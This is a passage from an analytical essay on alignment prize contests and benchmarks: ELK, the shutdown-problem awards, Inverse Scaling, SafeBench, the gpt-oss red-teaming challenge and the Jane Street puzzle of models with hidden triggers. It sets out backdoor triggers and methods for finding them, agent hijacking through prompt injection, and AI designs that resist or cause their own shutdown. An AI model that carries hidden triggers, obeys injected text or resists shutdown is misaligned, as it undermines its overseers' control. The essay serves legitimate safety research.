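The judging was less tidy than the rule suggests. The Center said it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and would not have time to correct its mistakes. Because the Center had published its reasons, one entrant with an honourable mention could argue in the comments that the counterexample did not apply to their proposal. After a long exchange, the organiser replying for the Center realised that he had been looking at a different submission by the same person. He agreed that the idea seemed more promising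 than those defeated by hidden codes, and sketched a new counterexample. The entrant posted a defence and later withdrew it.

### How much work the entrants repeated

The Alignment Research Center was surprised by how similar the proposals were. Some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered. Its summary groups about 90% of the submissions under about sixteen strategies, or roughly eleven proposals per strategy. Nobody won more than $20,000, so the Center evidently found nothing that deserved the $50,000 it had offered for a promising new idea.

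Holden Karnofsky, a member of the Center's board, entered and would have won $15,000 if he had been eligible. He estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours, including reading the problem and thinking about it on walks. If every proposal had taken that long, the 197 proposals would have taken about 4,000 to 6,000 hours, or two to three years of full-time work, and the Center would have paid between $46 and $70 an hour. At that rate, if just over half of the proposals covered ideas the Center already had, entrants would have spent at least 2,000 hours on them.

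Those figures are only illustrative. Karnofsky had little technical training but had often discussed alignment with Christiano, so he wasn't a typical entrant. Some people sent in several proposals after reading the problem once, and one alignment researcher read for five hours and then produced an idea in about an hour. The calculation also leaves out everyone who studied the problem but sent in nothing.

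The Center could have avoided some of this duplication by publishing every approach it had considered. But in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people the Center might hire. A newcomer who independently reaches an idea that experts have already rejected shows the ability the sponsor is looking for, and publishing the idea in advance would spoil the test. Entrants also learn from the exercise. Karnofsky wasn't excited about his own proposals as progress on alignment, but he felt that he had come to understand why the problem was hard.

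A sponsor who wants research more than recruits should publish the list. In the TopCoder experiment, people who couldn't see one another's code tried more approaches. ELK entrants mostly worked in private too, but they still converged, and they had all read the same report, with its diamond, two reporters and hints about what might work. Keeping entries secret doesn't produce variety if everyone begins from the same description of the problem. Giving a few groups differently worded versions might help, though nobody has tested that on an alignment prize.

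### What became public, and who got the credit

Entrants shared their proposals with the Center as private documents. They could publish them after the contest, or earlier if the Center had posted a counterexample. After entries closed, the Center published summaries but not all the submissions. It left entrants to post their own, and some did so in the comments. About 20 proposals fell outside the strategies in the summary, so readers could learn from those only if the entrants had posted them.

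Disclosing the full proposals only at the end suited the recruitment test, but it probably made the contest less productive as research, because people writing in February could not read the full proposals that had won in January. In the first phase the Center evaluated 30 proposals and awarded $70,000, or about $2,300 per proposal. If the final total includes that money, as the wording suggests, the average for the other 167 was about $1,200. The drop may also have come from less able entrants or stricter judging.

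David Dalrymple received $5,000 in retroactive prize money for an idea he credited partly to an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have the idea if he hadn't read Viteri's comment. He therefore suggested that the Center give Viteri a quarter of the award, and he believed that it had done so.

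Dalrymple got the figure from the Shapley value, which divides a payment according to what each person adds, averaged over every order in which the group could have come together. If the idea is worth 1, Dalrymple alone would have produced 0.5 on average, and Viteri alone nothing. Viteri therefore adds 0.5 if he joins second and nothing if he joins first. The average is 0.25, so his share of $5,000 is $1,250.

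A split award like this rewards someone for publishing a partial idea, which a prize for complete proposals would otherwise miss. It depended on Dalrymple volunteering that he had been helped, at a cost to himself. A sponsor could reduce that cost by setting aside separate money for people whom the winners name, as Boudreau and Lakhani did in their experiment. Viteri later won $10,000 for a full proposal of his own.

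### Two contests in 2023

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research, ran the AI Worldviews Contest to find arguments that might change its views on when very powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Under the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* rules, judges were to look for essays that uncovered or clarified considerations that changed their own beliefs. AI Alignment Awards, a separate project, promised up to $100,000 for an exceptional proposal on either of two technical problems.

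| Contest | Entries | Total awarded | Largest award | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize (four rounds) | About 99 | $60,000 | $7,500 | About $610 |
| ELK prize | 197 | $274,000 | $20,000 | About $1,390 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 135 | $225,000 | $50,000 | About $1,670 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | About $66,000 | $16,000 | About $560 |

Open Philanthropy paid six winners and cautioned that a different panel might reasonably have chosen others. One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. They reasoned that people who expected to be very rich or dead soon would save less, and interest rates would be higher. The essay had appeared online two months before the contest opened. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000, outside the contest, to the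 Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament it held in 2022.

The contest achieved little by its own criterion. When a reader asked how much the winners had changed the funder's thinking, an Open Philanthropy employee replied that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He added that the winners were bound to be more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, because the contest had asked for challenges to the judges' position. The essays may have influenced other readers more, but nobody measured that.

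Judging an essay by whether it changes the judge's mind also rewards people for knowing what the judge believes. The Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered a more extreme version of this test in 2022. It estimated a 20% chance of human-level general AI by 2043, and promised $500,000 for published analysis that moved its estimate down to 10% or up to 45%. FTX collapsed within two months, so there is no result to compare.

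The rules of AI Alignment Awards were better suited to producing reusable knowledge. A quarter of the marks were for explaining the limitations of one's own proposal, which an entrant in an ordinary contest would have little reason to do. Because of this rule, winners often say in the entries it published where they expect their proposals to fail. One winner lists several reasons why the proposed training method might be impractical, including that standard optimisation might not work on it.

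One of the two problems was the shutdown problem. It asks how to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable requirements conflict. The first is that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the AI should prefer the one with the higher expected value. The second is that if one action is better than another when shutdown happens and also better when it doesn't, the AI should prefer it, whatever effect it has on the chance of shutdown. These invented numbers show the conflict:

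| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

A is better than B whether or not shutdown happens, so the second requirement makes the AI prefer A to B. B and C have the same chance of shutdown, so the first requirement makes it prefer B to C. In the same way, it prefers C to D and D to A. Its preferences therefore form a cycle, and it can't settle on any of the four actions.

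Anyone can check this result in a few minutes, and it applies to proposals that Snyder had never seen. Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected it to be useful because people could ask which of the two requirements any new design fails to meet. Written contests can reward results like this without a leaderboard, and the result is just as valuable after a rival reads it.

### What later researchers did with the winning ideas

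Elliott Thornley, who won the largest of the Alignment Awards ($16,000), is one of the clearest examples of a winner who developed his idea further. He proposed training an AI to have no preference between being shut down earlier or later, even if someone makes one option slightly more attractive. Such an AI would not give anything up to change when it is shut down. Thornley later published a paper on the underlying problem in a philosophy journal. In 2024, he and several colleagues trained simple agents in small grid-like worlds with a reward based on the proposal. The agents learned to choose at random between shorter and longer runs while performing well in both.

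Thornley wrote in his entry that he intended to keep working on the idea, so the award may have done more to help readers find him than to help him. Another of the seven prizes went to Ethan Perez and colleagues for a paper that used language models to write tests of other models' behaviour. They had already released it in December 2022, so the prize did not cause the work. Other researchers used the paper widely, which is evidence that the judges picked useful work.

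Public comments sometimes added to what the judges knew. One winner suggested that researchers should represent how some human values depend on others, much as a diagram can show which events depend on which. John Wentworth, a judge, said the idea was new to him, and a reader replied with two earlier papers by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham that had attempted something similar.

The ELK proposals are harder to trace into later research. When the results came out, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of solving the whole problem. Later in 2022 the Center published a paper on how to reason formally about quantities while assuming they are unrelated until shown otherwise, a question it by then considered central to ELK. That approach was not among the strategies in the prize summary. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 alone and shared another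 $5,000, later joined the Center and then led it. But he had worked at OpenAI at the same time as Christiano, so they did not meet through the contest.

In the examples that are easy to trace, someone, usually the winner, kept working on the problem after the award. Garrabrant wrote a more formal paper with Manheim, Turner proposed a different way to limit side effects, and Thornley ran experiments. A sponsor could encourage this by reserving part of the prize for follow-up work a year later, whoever does it.

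### The 2026 argument over essay prizes

In July 2026, OscarD argued that new donors to AI safety should consider prizes, partly because donors can pay later. A donor whose investments are growing quickly could more than double the money before paying it out, and by then AI might help with the judging. OscarD also suggested annual awards for the best alignment papers, perhaps only for people outside the leading AI companies, who would care more about the cash. But he worried that experts would spend a lot of time on subjective judging, and that entrants would learn to write what the judges wanted to hear.

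Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, replied that he had become more doubtful about essay prizes since the days of the Future Fund. He thought that people who like prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants. In his view, an organiser has to approach promising people directly, make it easy to take part and give quick feedback, all of which matter more than a large pot of money. He thought the book review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten had been very good at finding writers, while some of Open Philanthropy's much larger essay prizes had produced less impressive work. He would like to see something closer to a Nobel Prize for AI safety, in which a trusted panel honours the year's best work and any money is secondary. Another reader, Chris Leong, answered that money can help a new prize become prestigious.

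The earlier contests mostly support Austin. The ELK prize's organisers answered questions and commented on rough drafts, and the prize attracted more entries than the Worldviews Contest, even though its largest award was less than half the size. It also set a narrower problem and had a well-known researcher promoting it, so the feedback may not explain the higher number of entries. The decline of the AI Alignment Prize fits Leong's point as well as Austin's, because the organisers had neither much money nor an established reputation, and they could not build a reputation without money.

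Austin (2026), in *Manifund Essay Prize*, offered three $500 awards and allowed only four days for new entries. A short deadline limits how much unpaid work people do, but it also favours ideas they already have.

Open calls have become harder to run since the ELK prize because AI has made entries easy to write. The organisers of one essay contest on the Effective Altruism Forum removed roughly half of the submissions from their public list for falling below a quality bar, and many of those were AI-written. Requiring every entry to be public, as the AI Alignment Prize did, would now leave readers with many weak entries to sort through. A published list of counterexamples could help, because entrants could use AI to test their ideas against it before asking a person to read them.

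## Alignment prizes for tests, data and puzzles

People have to read every entry in an essay contest. If entrants submit a dataset, a benchmark or a program instead, the organisers can test whether it does what its author claims, and so can anyone else once it is public. Several alignment contests since 2022 have asked for such entries.

| Contest | Prize money on offer | Entries | What entrants submitted |
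|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022–2023) | $250,000 | 99 | A dataset, results on GPT-3, and an argument that the task matters |
| SafeBench (2024–2025) | $250,000 | Nearly 100 | A safety benchmark, ideally with code |
| gpt-oss challenge (2025) | $500,000 | More than 600 | A write-up and up to five findings as data files |
| Jane Street puzzle (2026) | $50,000 | About 100 | A write-up of an attempt to find hidden triggers |

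### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Language models get better at most tasks as developers train them with more computing power. The Inverse Scaling Prize paid people to find tasks on which larger models do worse, because such failures may point to a flaw in how developers train the models. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues organised the contest and describe it in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Each entry included at least 300 questions with answers, a plot of how the different sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 did on them, and an explanation of why failure would matter.

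People find the winning tasks easy. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, and larger models were more likely to correct the mistake. In another, the model has to judge whether taking a bet was the right decision. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, so the bet loses $46.70 on average. He takes it and wins. In the ten worked examples, every good bet had won and every bad one had lost. Larger models picked up that pattern and answered that David had made the right decision.

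Meaningless inverse scaling is easy to produce. A list of true-or-false questions with the answers swapped would show inverse scaling, so contractors checked a sample from each winning task and agreed with at least 98% of the answers. An entrant could also try many tasks on GPT-3 and submit whichever happened to show the trend. GPT-3 came in four sizes, so if a task has no real trend and noise puts the four scores in random order, there is a 1 in 24 chance that they fall steadily from the smallest model to the largest.

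To guard against this, the organisers also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which served the same purpose as a private test set. DeepMind's Chinchilla also had four sizes, so requiring a steady fall on both series would let through only one meaningless task in 576 if the noise in the two was unrelated. The judging criteria also included whether the effect still appeared when someone rebuilt the task from its written description.

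The contest had two rounds. First-round entrants received reviewers' comments and results on other models, and could submit an improved version in the second. McKenzie and colleagues awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000, one more than planned, but did not award the $100,000 grand prize or any of the five $20,000 second prizes. Many of the tasks showed a clear trend but did not demonstrate that the failure would have serious consequences for anyone using a model.

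Withholding the top prizes was reasonable, and it saved the sponsor from paying $100,000 for a finding of little importance. But no entry won a top prize partly because entrants, who could measure a trend on GPT-3 before submitting, had no similar way to test whether a task was important.

The organisers provided most of the explanation. They compared the winning tasks with examples from earlier research and grouped them by four likely causes, such as the model repeating memorised text instead of following the instructions in its prompt. The winners, including one who took part anonymously as "The Floating Droid", became co-authors of the paper. Anyone may reuse the winning datasets if they credit the source. The release did not include the 88 losing entries, so people can't check them to see whether someone has already tried an idea.

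### How larger models changed the findings

Some of the trends soon reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the winning tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version took nearly five times as much computation to train as the largest model in the contest. Performance recovered on six of the eleven tasks. (McKenzie and colleagues count seven, but note that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of them.) Adding one worked example to the prompt removed the steady decline on all eleven tasks.

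GPT-4 then answered all the betting questions correctly, but it still did badly on a task that asks for a famous quotation with a different ending. As models got larger, they first got better and then worse at a prompt injection task, in which text that a model is only supposed to process contains instructions.

Many of the winning entries were therefore out of date as predictions about future models before the organisers' full paper came out. They were more useful as data, because researchers discovered the reversals by running these tasks on new models and learned that a trend across small models can be a poor guide to larger ones. This reuse was not entirely independent, since Kim was also one of the contest's organisers. Still, a prize that paid only for the best score on a fixed test would not have produced eleven new tests for researchers to rerun.

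### Benchmarks that people were already using

SafeBench was a contest for complete benchmarks in robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications, and it was open for eleven months. The Center for AI Safety received nearly 100 submissions and awarded $250,000 to eight of them, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Three won first prizes of $50,000 each, according to the Center's list of winners, and the other five won $20,000 each. The criteria listed in *Challenges or prizes related to top problems* included appropriate difficulty and whether the entry came with code.

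The first prizes went to AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent through the material it reads; Cybench, which tests hacking skills; and BackdoorLLM, which covers hidden triggers. Invariant Labs built AgentDojo with ETH Zurich, released it in 2024 and presented it at a leading machine-learning conference that year. The US government's AI Safety Institute used it to test agents in January 2025, three months before the award. The prize recognised work that was already succeeding, much as the AI Alignment Awards did with Perez's paper.

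A group of students and professors at Stanford created Cybench, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. It consists of 40 problems from hacking competitions. When the benchmark appeared in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of them without help. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it had tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench problems and that the model could solve nearly all of them when given thirty attempts at each. Developers used the benchmark, but its scores no longer separate the strongest models. AgentDojo should last longer because researchers can add new tasks and attacks to it.

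The judges had to choose winners before knowing which benchmarks would last. A sponsor could hold back part of the money for two years and then award it to the benchmarks that outside researchers used most. This would also give the winners a reason to keep their benchmarks up to date.

### Reports of flaws in an open model

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company also launched a $500,000 Kaggle contest at the same time to find unknown flaws in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Entrants had three weeks.

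The rules in *Red‑Teaming Challenge* allowed each team to submit up to five distinct findings, each as a separate data file in a standard format. Teams also had to write up their strategy, how they discovered the flaws, their tools, what harm might follow and what they had learned. A notebook that reproduced the results was optional.

More than 5,900 people took part in OpenAI's red-teaming challenge and produced over 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). The judges chose ten winning teams, including the company Holistic AI. The timetable gave the judges 16 days, so they had to review nearly 40 entries a day. If every team had reported five findings, the judges would have had almost 190 findings to review each day and little time to reproduce any of them.

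Fifteen teams presented their work at an online workshop after the contest. Durner, one of the presenters, praised another team's report for including code with clear steps for running its analysis. The flaw that report described also appeared in o4-mini, which OpenAI had not released for download. Other researchers could therefore use the team's code to check different models, which they could not have done with only a score.

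When the contest opened, Weedon (2025) pointed out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that it rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. Paying only for new findings discourages teams from repeating known ones, but it also means that a strange failure almost nobody will encounter can win, while a careful measurement of how often a well-known failure harms users cannot. A sponsor who wants both kinds of work should pay for the measurements separately.

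### Three models with hidden triggers

For its 2026 puzzle, the trading firm Jane Street altered three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Each copy behaved normally until it received a particular kind of input, called a trigger. The Dwarkesh Podcast announced in February that Jane Street would pay $50,000 "for the best attempts and write-ups", and that the firm wasn't sure anyone could succeed. Entrants could download the models or use them online, where they could also see some of the models' internal activity. They could also practise on a much smaller model.

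*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up, three solved the first large model, and nobody solved the other two. In the warm-up, the first 15 digits of π made the model recite the golden ratio. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, in which simple rules decide which cells of a grid live or die, and the model responded by working out the next board. Jane Street did not disclose the triggers for the other two large models.

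Adam Kruger announced in March that he had solved all three. His supposed triggers made the models comply with requests they normally refused, and another entrant congratulated him on a complete solution. The results came out seven weeks later and showed that he was wrong about every model. DeepSeek's models will go along with many odd requests when asked to play a role, and he had mistaken this for the planted behaviour.

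Other entrants were more cautious but had the same difficulty. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard describes changing one detail of a prompt at a time and repeating promising prompts on the other models. This eliminated several ideas, but the strongest remaining result, a change in how the first model wrote login code, was unrelated to the official trigger.

In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon and a teammate went further and found strings of text that made each large model repeat a certain word. As a control, they looked for strings that produced the same words from a different altered model or from the original DeepSeek-V3, and found none that worked as well. The tests were good, but the team's answer for the first model was also wrong. Entrants could show that a behaviour was unusual and repeatable, but not that someone had planted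 it. Only the organisers, who knew the triggers, could easily check an answer.

### Whether finding the trigger produces a method

Several entrants compared the altered model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with those of the original. They then exaggerated the difference:

new weights = original + α × (altered − original),

where α is greater than 1. Zxsimon's team did this to the warm-up model and let it write without a prompt. It began to recite the golden ratio. An automatic search for inputs that would produce the same text then turned up phrases containing "pi".

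When the team applied the same technique to the large models, it produced encyclopedia-like passages in various languages. Kruger never tried it but believes it would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously. Zxsimon's experience is a reason to doubt that, though a different α, or changing different weights, might have worked.

Another approach was to work out which pieces of text the altered weights responded to most strongly. Kruger did this for the first large model and got many full stops and capital O's. He dismissed them as noise and pursued the word "October" instead, but the full stops represented dead cells on the board and the O's represented living ones. Jane Street lists this kind of analysis among the three approaches that won, so entrants using similar methods succeeded or failed depending on which results they discarded. A useful write-up has to explain that choice as well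 as the calculation.

The puzzle therefore provides little evidence that solving it produces a method that works on other models. No entrant's method worked on all four models, even though the three large ones began as copies of the same model. Comparing weights also requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

Researchers have run into similar limits without a prize. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues had one team train two nearly identical models, one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and asked another team to identify the harmful one. Methods that worked on image models had few counterparts for language models, and the second team needed hints with language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams at Anthropic to investigate a model with a concealed aim. Three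 succeeded, and the team that failed could not inspect the model's weights or training data. That experiment was better suited to comparing methods because the researchers controlled what each team could use. Microsoft announced a practical scanner for hidden triggers in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), in the same month as the puzzle.

Kruger's correction may be the most reusable product of the puzzle. He left his original claim online, explained where he had gone wrong and described the controls he should have run, but he won nothing for the correction. The two unsolved models are also valuable as long as their triggers stay secret, because nobody can tune a new detection method to triggers they don't know.

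### Rules that would reward the method

MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes an earlier contest, held in 2023, that paid for methods more directly. Entrants searched for four secret triggers in an image classifier. The organisers offered $1,000 for each trigger, split among everyone who identified it, and made successful entrants co-authors of the final report. They rejected entries that lacked code, that they could not reproduce, or that relied entirely on other people's existing code. Two teams found all four triggers, two found three, and one found one. A method that finds four triggers is more likely to find a fifth than a method that has found only one. The prize fund was $4,000, less than a tenth of Jane Street's, though image classifiers are much easier to search.

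Puzzles that ask for an explanation are harder to solve by guessing. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* concerns a small model that detects eight features of a text, such as whether it mentions food. The model stores seven of them in the usual way. Solvers must identify the eighth and explain how the model represents it. Someone who guesses has a one-in-eight chance of naming the right feature but is unlikely to guess how the model stores it.

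A sponsor could combine these ideas by asking for a program instead of an answer. After entries closed, the organisers would run each program on a new set of models, some with planted triggers and some without. Entrants would lose points for false alarms, which would have exposed Kruger's mistake, and the winning method would have worked on models its author had never seen. The main expense would be computing. According to zxsimon, Jane Street used about 20,000 GPU hours to prepare its three large models, so the contest would have to use smaller ones.

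Another 2026 prize already uses small models and decoys. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offers seven similar models, of which one has an undeclared trigger, five are decoys, and one is a teaching example that reveals its own trigger. Before the contest began, the organisers published a cryptographic commitment, a code computed from the answer. The code doesn't reveal the answer, but it lets everyone confirm afterwards that the organisers haven't changed the answer.

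The payment rule is less sensible because it pays people to withhold a solution. ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* says the prize doubles every day until 21 July. If the first person to claim the prize receives its value at that time, someone who finds the trigger early should wait another day unless there is at least an even chance that a rival will claim it first.

### Paying for a test or for a score on a test

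Someone who builds a test earns credit only when other people run it and so, unlike the winner of a leaderboard contest, has little to gain from secrecy. AgentDojo's creators published it months before they won any prize. Getting test-makers to disclose their work therefore costs a sponsor much less than getting people competing for a score to do so.

Authors can overfit a test, much as entrants overfit to a leaderboard, by searching for questions on which current models happen to do badly. A prize can limit this by running the tests on models that entrants can't see, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did. Tests also lose value after publication because models improve and developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Authors can slow this down by keeping some questions private and publishing the procedure for writing new ones.

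Even a good test only shows that a problem exists. A sponsor could therefore run one contest for tests and, a year later, a second for published methods that do well on the private part of the best test. The second contest would also show whether the test measured anything that researchers could improve without gaming it.

### Findings too risky to publish in full

A contest for finding flaws will sometimes produce a report that helps attackers. With ordinary software, researchers usually tell the manufacturer privately and give it time, often 90 days, to fix the problem before they publish. Delay helps less with an open-weight model, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. It is more useful when the same flaw affects models that companies run on their own servers, as one of the gpt-oss findings did. Organisers would then need to warn every affected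 company, including the sponsor's competitors.

Entrants may resist delaying publication because a rival could publish first. Organisers can protect them by recording when each entry arrived. The Ramanujan Machine project's 2026 mathematics challenge records entrants' names and submission times and encourages public discussion, but asks people not to post complete solutions before 1 August. This is meant to keep the judging fair, but the same arrangement would let someone prove they made a dangerous finding first without publishing it.

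Some findings will still be dangerous after 90 days, such as a reliable way to get a model's help with a biological weapon. For these, organisers could give the full report only to the judges, the affected developers and a few vetted researchers. The public version would describe the general type of flaw, how often it appears, which models have it and what reduces it. A second team could try to reproduce the result in private and announce only whether it succeeded.

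Restricted disclosure prevents most researchers from checking the work or building on it. It could also become an excuse for hiding embarrassing results, so someone other than the affected company should decide whether to restrict a report, and should reconsider the decision on a fixed date. The rules should promise the same prize for a restricted report as for a public one. Otherwise entrants will either publish something they shouldn't or avoid the most serious problems.

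Contests for detection methods can largely avoid the difficulty by planting harmless behaviours. Those Jane Street has revealed so far were reciting the golden ratio and playing the Game of Life, so entrants could publish everything they learned about finding them.

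## Studies of whether judges can recognise good research

Judges of research ideas have no known right answer to compare entries with, unlike contest organisers who have planted a trigger in a model. If experienced people often disagree about which of two ideas is better, a prize partly rewards luck, and entrants have less reason to do careful work.

### How ten researchers judged alignment proposals

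In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to know whether AI models can judge safety research, so they first needed reliable human opinions for comparison. They started from 93 project proposals that researchers had pitched to a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted these proposals, added some questions of their own, and settled on 45. The model then wrote three new proposals for each question.

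Ten people with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the 135 new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The pairs did not confer, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched those of the other pair 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards, it matched 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the researcher reported strong confidence, which happened in only 65 of the 353 comparisons. Discussion seems to have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions to trust, without making them agree more in general.

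For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal in 77% of these pairs. That estimate often combines one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second, which adds noise. In the 50 pairs where the same second researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

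A prize panel can't discard the entries its judges feel unsure about, because it has to choose among everything it receives. The 77% figure is therefore optimistic for a panel that reads as quickly as these researchers did. A sponsor who collected first impressions would get a result closer to 53%.

The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. More time would probably help, because recordings of the discussions show that 17% of disagreements arose when somebody had misread the proposal, 6% when both readers found it confusing, and 9% when one didn't know about earlier work.

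A sponsor could catch some of these mistakes by letting entrants correct factual errors in a draft review. One ELK entrant informally corrected an organiser who had confused two of his submissions. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and only an experiment can show whether a technique works. Another 21% came from different views about how much importance, tractability and novelty should count, which the sponsor can settle by setting their relative weights in the rules.

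### How AI judges compared

The best of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best would typically have scored about as well. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, which is some evidence of real skill. None of the other 18 models did clearly better than guessing.

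Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, the model picked the researchers' favourite in only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Prize judges usually compare answers to the same question. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

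Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) similarly reports that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts on whether an idea is new.

A contest would make these weaknesses worse. If entrants know which model will judge their work, they can privately score hundreds of drafts with it and submit the highest-scoring one. This is the same overfitting that affects leaderboards, but without a daily limit on submissions.

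### When two committees reviewed the same papers

People who review finished papers also disagree often. In 2014, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. According to Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, the committees reached different decisions on 43 papers, or 26%. That figure understates their disagreement, because committees that reject most submissions will agree on many by chance. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had chosen at random, that share would have been a little over three quarters.

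The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. It is mildly encouraging that decisions had not become less consistent even though the conference had grown much larger.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) also compares reviewers' quality scores for the 2014 papers with later citations. The scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but they had some among rejected papers that came out elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. A conference that accepts hundreds of papers mainly needs reviewers who can identify poor ones, but a prize with one winner depends almost entirely on judges who can identify good ones.

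### What a judge's mistakes do to the incentive

Suppose a judge compares two entries and picks the better one with probability q. The better entry wins with probability q and the worse one with probability 1 − q, so having the better entry raises the chance of winning by

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

When two entries compete for a $50,000 prize, submitting the better one instead of the worse one raises an entrant's expected winnings by $27,000 if the judge is right 77% of the time, but by only $10,000 if the judge is right 60% of the time. An entrant who needed another $15,000 worth of time to make the better entry would spend it in the first case but not in the second.

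| How often each judge is right | Value of having the better entry, one judge | Value with a majority vote of three judges |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| 60% | $10,000 | $14,800 |
| 77% | $27,000 | $36,600 |
| 83% | $33,000 | $42,300 |

Adding judges helps most when each is fairly good. The last column also assumes that the judges' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely if the judges all come from the same small field.

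The calculation covers only two entries and a single prize, and it ignores any reputation an entrant gains by publishing. It also treats q as fixed, although judges find it harder to separate entries of similar quality. An entrant considering a small improvement therefore has even less to gain than the table implies.

It also treats agreement between people as if it were accuracy. If two judges are equally good and make unrelated mistakes, they agree with probability a = q² + (1 − q)², and it follows that

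2q − 1 = √(2a − 1).

Agreement of 77% would then mean that each judge is right about 87% of the time, and the advantage would be worth about $37,000. But judges who follow the same fashion can agree and both be wrong, which would make the advantage worth less. We can't tell from TASTE which correction is larger, because it measures whether people agreed about the proposals, not how the projects turned out.

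### More entries and less time for each

Unreliable judging also attracts weak entries. If a judge picks the better of two entries 60% of the time, the worse one has a 40% chance of winning, which is worth an average of $20,000 when the prize is $50,000. The chance is much smaller in a large contest, but AI has made passable entries so easy to write that a small chance may be enough reason to enter. With more entries, judges have less time for each and make more mistakes.

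In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. It did so because AI had made such papers quick to write and moderators were receiving too many. A prize sponsor usually can't leave the screening to journals and conferences, because nobody else has reviewed the entries yet.

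If four readers spent ten minutes on each of the 708 papers in the 2026 ARC Prize, as in TASTE, they would need about 470 hours in total. Careful checking takes far longer. First Proof (2026), a non-profit project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, brought thirty expert reviewers together for two days in October to grade five systems' answers to ten problems. At that rate of 60 days of work for at most 50 answers, 708 papers would take one reviewer more than three years.

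### What AI agents leave for contests with a numerical target

A sponsor could avoid subjective judging by setting a numerical target, such as making a model less deceptive on a set of public tests. But AI agents can now do much of the work of meeting such targets. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 working on ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts.

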